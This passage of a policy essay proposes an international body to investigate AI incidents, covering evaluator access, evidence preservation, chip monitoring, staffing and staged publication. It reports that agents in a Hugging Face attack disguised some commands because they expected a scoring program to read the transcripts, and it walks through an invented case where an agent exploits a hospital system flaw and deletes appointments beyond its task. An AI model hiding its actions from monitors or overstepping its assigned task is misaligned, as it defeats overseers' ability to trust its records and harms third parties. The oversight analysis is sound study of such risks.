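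Governments also test models by agreement with the companies. Perez traces the American government's influence over releases to voluntary memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. By May 2026 the government had extended them to Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June OpenAI delayed releasing a model at the government's request, under protest, though it could apparently have refused.

### What evaluators can see

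METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has more direct access to the evidence than either panel. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

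Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked for the full version, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

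METR has worked on different terms in other cases. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was carried out inside OpenAI and examined the attack on Hugging Face.

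| METR's work | Access | The company's control |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI set the dates and questions and could redact non-public information |
| Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part; it redacted nothing |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks, interviews and internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the key evidence |

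A company's control over the scope of an inquiry can matter as much as its control over the text of the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report contains the full account of what happened before and after the attack. The investigators were not asked to examine OpenAI's response to the incident, so they couldn't judge how well the company had handled it.

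METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. A monitoring body should insist on the same right and refuse any agreement that lets the subject of an inquiry veto the report or choose its dates.

### Opening an inquiry

Governments, victims, providers and the monitoring body's own staff should all be able to start an inquiry. If governments alone could do so, the body would receive few frivolous complaints, but it would miss cases that governments preferred to ignore. Wider access would bring in a large number of reports, many of them mistaken. A duty officer could check whether each report gives reasonable grounds to suspect a dangerous deployment. For alarms from automated screening, the officer should also require a second, independent piece of evidence, because most alarms about rare events are false.

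No single government should be able to stop an inquiry. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent. Any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty body's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no state had used this right by 2025, presumably because accusing another government is politically risky even when the procedure is easy. This is another reason to let parties other than governments request inquiries.

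The body's own staff could start with public information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. One is a database that collects news, official publications, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard it. Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a version for monitoring AI, because they wouldn't need permission from any state or company. Her version would mainly track new models and computing hardware, but analysts could add reports of harm.

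Such a database would miss hidden events like the Medicare breach. Providers need to report these events to both the monitoring body and the victim. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states drew up a convention that requires a country where a nuclear accident happens to notify, directly or through the IAEA, other countries that the accident may affect. An AI monitoring body could relay warnings from companies in a similar way. A provider would send it one report, and its duty officer would pass the warning to a contact in the affected country who is available day and night. That would have avoided the unread email at Services Australia, though not the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach.

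### Preserving the evidence

The body should send preservation notices within 24 hours of opening an inquiry, before it knows who was responsible. For an AI agent, the evidence includes the exact text the model received and produced, the commands it ran, its version and settings, and the account and billing records. For a drone, it includes the wreckage and a copy of the onboard computer's storage. Existing rules offer little guidance on what to keep. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully specified what operators must preserve after someone stops a system.

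A provider can keep its files at first and give the monitoring body only a hash of each one, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. Investigators who later get access to the files can check them against the hashes. To limit the amount of data stored and the loss of privacy, a preservation notice should cover a narrow period and expire after, say, 90 days unless the body renews it.

Hashes can't show whether a record was accurate when the provider made it. Wijk and colleagues evaluated Hugging Face transcripts and found that in about 7% of them, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. The changes were small, but the agents had made them because they expected a scoring program to read the transcripts. Providers should therefore record agents' actions from a separate system that the agents can't reach.

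### Access by law, contract or consent

A monitoring body can get a provider's evidence most quickly if the provider consents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get "employee-like access", and that the company was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Rival companies can accept the same evaluator, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when they took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it, and is most likely to do so when an inquiry is going badly for it.

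Access required by contract is harder to refuse. Governments could buy AI services only from providers that agree to open the relevant logs to the monitoring body after a serious incident. Cloud companies could put a similar clause in their agreements with customers. Such a clause could have let an outside investigator read the Israeli military files that Microsoft's reviewers did not open. Some customers would refuse to sign, and an intelligence agency could move to another supplier or build its own servers.

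Access required by law is the most dependable kind, but a country can enforce it only where it has jurisdiction. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop an AI system. That right should also cover inquiries after the event, when there may no longer be a system to stop. Investigators would also need to visit offices and interview employees without their managers present. A monitoring body could begin with access by consent and contract while countries pass such laws, but it should tell readers which kind of access it had in each case.

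### Data centres, chips and drone computers

Data centres are a more promising target for routine inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could check one another's large AI projects without giving away their models or data. Inspectors would have to establish that chips are being used as declared, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

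Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

- security features in the chips, which keep traces of their work
- network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use, combined with checks on the declared work
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a small set of chips that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration is probably accurate for those samples. The inspectors would then compare the computing needed for all the declared work with the amount implied by the sensors' power readings. If the declared work explains only 70% of that amount, the operator would have to account for the rest.

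Each complete layer could provide assurance by itself, so a state would have to defeat several to cheat. But Baker and colleagues say that states will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation, though they work badly if few people know about a violation and all of them are loyal.

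The proposal covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at up to 700 watts each, can draw about seven megawatts before cooling. A site like that is hard to hide because it needs a large power connection and buys its chips from very few suppliers. A drone needs only one small computer, such as the Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and may draw about 25 watts. Smugglers can carry a useful number of these computers in a suitcase, and each draws too little power to be located through its electricity use.

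Krawec thinks a hardware inventory for data centres, modelled on the IAEA's lists of nuclear material, is unrealistic until a central body can compel companies to submit one. Even a perfect inventory of data centres would leave out the computers in drones. Wreckage is a better source of information about these, and a monitoring body could combine several countries' records of recovered parts and serial numbers.

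Chip monitoring is also a poor way to catch a provider's customers misusing its models. A data centre that serves millions of people can pass every inspection while one customer uses it to hack a bank, because the attack takes a tiny share of the computing power and looks like ordinary work. Chip monitoring might help an inquiry by showing whether a provider's logs leave out a large amount of activity, but it wouldn't reveal one missing conversation.

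### Investigators, appointments and money

A small permanent staff should run the inquiries and call on a standing roster of specialists in fields such as drone electronics, malware and satellite images. The UN uses a similar roster to investigate chemical attacks. Investigators should not work on cases involving their own government or a recent employer. This rule will exclude some of the best candidates, since many people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that make them.

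METR's assignments give a rough idea of the staff and money needed. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is 27.5 person-weeks, so twenty inquiries of that size a year would take 550 person-weeks, or about 12 full-time investigators if each works 46 weeks. Wijk and colleagues also used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. OpenAI supplied those credits for free, but a monitoring body should have enough money to buy its own, which would cost about $8 million for 20 inquiries. Managers, laboratories, lawyers and travel would add to this, and an inquiry like the one into Douma would take far longer.

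The monitoring body will also need good security, because hackers and intelligence agencies will want the logs it collects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with code names for the most sensitive projects. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key it used for public models in the spring of 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

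If a single government appoints a monitoring body's members, it can shut the body down, even a respected one. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board from 2022 until January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. In November 2026, members of Congress proposed a new board that would also cover AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The new board could be very useful inside the United States, but it would need better protection than its predecessor had, and other countries might not trust it to investigate American companies or forces.

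For an international body, an independent committee could nominate the leaders and a majority of member states could elect them. Staggered, single six-year terms would make it hard to replace all the leaders at once or reward one for obedience. The mandate should not require annual renewal, so that nobody can end the monitoring by blocking a vote.

The body's funding needs similar protection. Member states could approve a five-year budget in advance, with no contributor providing more than a tenth of it. They could also charge large AI providers a fee set by law, as long as a public treasury collected the money and a company couldn't cut its payment after a critical report. A body with guaranteed money and long terms may become slow or careless, so outside auditors should check its spending and publish how often it misses its deadlines.

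The UN General Assembly could create a monitoring body without the Security Council. In December 2016 it voted 105 to 15 to set up an organisation that builds case files on crimes in Syria, and Russia couldn't veto the decision. A coalition of willing governments, like the one that replaced the UN panel on North Korea, would be quicker to form, but its findings would carry less weight with countries outside it. If a coalition came first, it should admit any state that accepted its rules and keep officials from member governments out of the investigations.

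### Publishing in stages

An AI monitoring body could publish its findings in stages, as air accident investigators do. It could issue an alert before it fully understood an incident, then report the facts, and name those responsible only at the end. Under international rules, air accident investigators send out a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish the final one within a year if possible. If they can't, they issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

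| Stage | Target, from detection | Content | Standard of proof | Right of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early alert | 7 days | What may have happened and how others can protect themselves; no suspects | Reasonable grounds to suspect | One day, to correct errors |
| Interim facts | 45 days | What happened and what the AI system did | Balance of probabilities | One week; replies printed |
| Attribution | 6 months | Who was responsible | Clear and convincing evidence | 30 days; replies printed and answered |

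These targets are demanding but realistic. Bellingcat's first findings on Douma, Microsoft's second review and the inquiry into the Khan Shaykhun attack each met or came close to one of them.

American courts use the standard of "clear and convincing evidence" in some civil cases. It is stricter than the balance of probabilities and less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under this standard the body would attribute responsibility less often, but naming a government or company as responsible on a probability of 51% would soon ruin the body's reputation. The body should also grade each finding separately, as the OPCW's fact-finding mission did.

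Air accident investigators aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for airlines to cooperate. An AI monitoring body can keep some of that advantage by having one team establish what happened and another determine who was responsible, as the OPCW did in Syria. But both teams should start work on the first day, to avoid a gap between their findings like the one in the Douma inquiry.

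An early alert may prompt the culprit to delete evidence, or cause panic over something that turns out to be a software fault. Before publishing one, the monitoring body should send notices to preserve evidence and privately warn likely victims. If an alert is wrong, the body should publish the correction as prominently as the alert.

### An invented case

Suppose an intruder enters the booking system of a hospital in Lisbon and deletes two weeks of appointments. Staff discover the loss on day 1 and report it to the monitoring body. The duty officer reads the server's log and sees 60 commands in ten minutes, with a new approach after each error. A skilled person could hardly read and type that fast, and an ordinary script wouldn't usually adapt so well, so the officer has grounds to suspect an AI agent and opens an inquiry.

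By day 2, the hospital, the largest providers and the main cloud companies have received notices to preserve their records for the hour of the attack. On day 3, two specialists from the roster copy the hospital's server. On day 4, the body privately warns other hospitals that use the same booking software, and two of them find traces of the same intruder. On day 7, the body issues a public alert describing the flaw in the software and warning that an AI agent may have exploited it, without naming a suspect.

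The providers then search their logs for an agent that sent commands at the same moments. An unrelated agent that sent 100 commands at random times during the ten minutes would have sent one in about a sixth of the 600 seconds, so it would match about ten of the hospital's 60 commands by chance. Even among a million such agents, the best would almost certainly match fewer than 30. On day 12, one provider finds a session that matches 57. This is almost certainly not a coincidence, but the investigators still have to check that the two companies' clocks agree.

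On day 16, the investigators read the session at the provider's office. A company in Canada had asked the agent to collect hospital waiting times for a comparison website. The agent found the flaw, used it to look for the figures and deleted the appointments while trying to clear an error. The interim report on day 45 sets out these facts, along with a reply from the company, which claims that someone stole its API key.

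The attribution team tests that claim and finds that the agent sent the waiting times to the company's own server and that an employee opened the file the next morning. On day 170 the body reports that the company ran the agent, that there is no evidence anyone ordered the break-in, and that the provider's monitoring missed it. Courts and regulators can then decide whether either company broke the law.

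If the intruder had instead run a downloaded model on a private computer, the providers' searches would find nothing. In its interim report, the body would confirm the intrusion but call the use of AI only "possible", and it might never identify the intruder. The body would also have to state which providers had searched and which had refused, since the records of a provider that refused could contain a match.

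This example also depends on the hospital noticing the missing appointments. If the agent had only copied files, as in the Medicare breach, the inquiry might have begun months later, when the provider reviewed its old logs.

### Which objections stand

States will object that inspectors could expose military secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, under which an inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens and let inspectors choose rooms at random. This might work at a data centre, but it won't work for the logs of an autonomous weapon, because an enemy could use the details an inspector needs, such as how the software recognises a target, to fool the weapon. No army is likely to open those logs during a war, so in military cases the body will have to rely on wreckage, witnesses and leaks.

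Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse an inquiry into an incident than to refuse a study like METR's at Anthropic. METR lost most of its best evidence there because it was studying how the company makes better models, which competitors want to know. Incident investigators mostly need to know what a finished system did. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 direct quotations from its agents' reasoning but let them paraphrase other passages. They wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. If a company does have a real secret to protect, a second group of experts could read the full report in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supports it. Byrne's request for a confidential copy follows similar reasoning.

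A false accusation is dangerous, particularly if a government might retaliate for an attack that its rival didn't commit. Waiting to attribute an attack until the evidence meets a high standard of proof makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Journalists may also name a suspect as soon as they read the alert. The body should have no power to impose sanctions, so that others have to examine its evidence before they act on it. Similarly, Baker and colleagues recommend that if verification tools can also enforce rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement. The body would also need legal immunity or good insurance, because a wealthy company can punish a small organisation with a lawsuit even if the company loses.

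Capture is a harder problem, because investigators can come to sympathise with a company without taking its money. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from companies for these assessments. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors' authority comes from law.

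Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Any evaluator who depends on invitations will feel the same pressure, but it doesn't always prevent public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with the company and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

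As a partial remedy, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra, who works with METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, concedes that even the report on that investigation left out the team's prompts and code. Publication also can't expose a bias in evidence that the company has redacted. The objection is strong against today's voluntary arrangements but weaker against a body with its own powers and budget, because a legal right of access would remove the fear of losing the next invitation.

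The hardest objection to answer is that a great power such as Russia, China or the United States could decline to join, ignore every letter from the monitoring body and tell its companies to do the same. A government can also shut investigators out without meaning to. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of the company's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and didn't fully restore access until 1 July. A similar order during an inquiry could stop an international team from testing the model it was investigating.

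A monitoring body cannot force a powerful state to open its files, whatever its voting rules or funding. It could still investigate through victims, recovered weapons and companies in other countries, and it could publish each refusal with the date and the evidence it had requested. These methods would work fairly well when another country holds part of the evidence, as when a Russian drone lands in Ukraine or an American company's AI agent enters an Australian server. They would work very badly when a great power uses AI against people on its own territory, because its government controls the victims, the witnesses and the logs.
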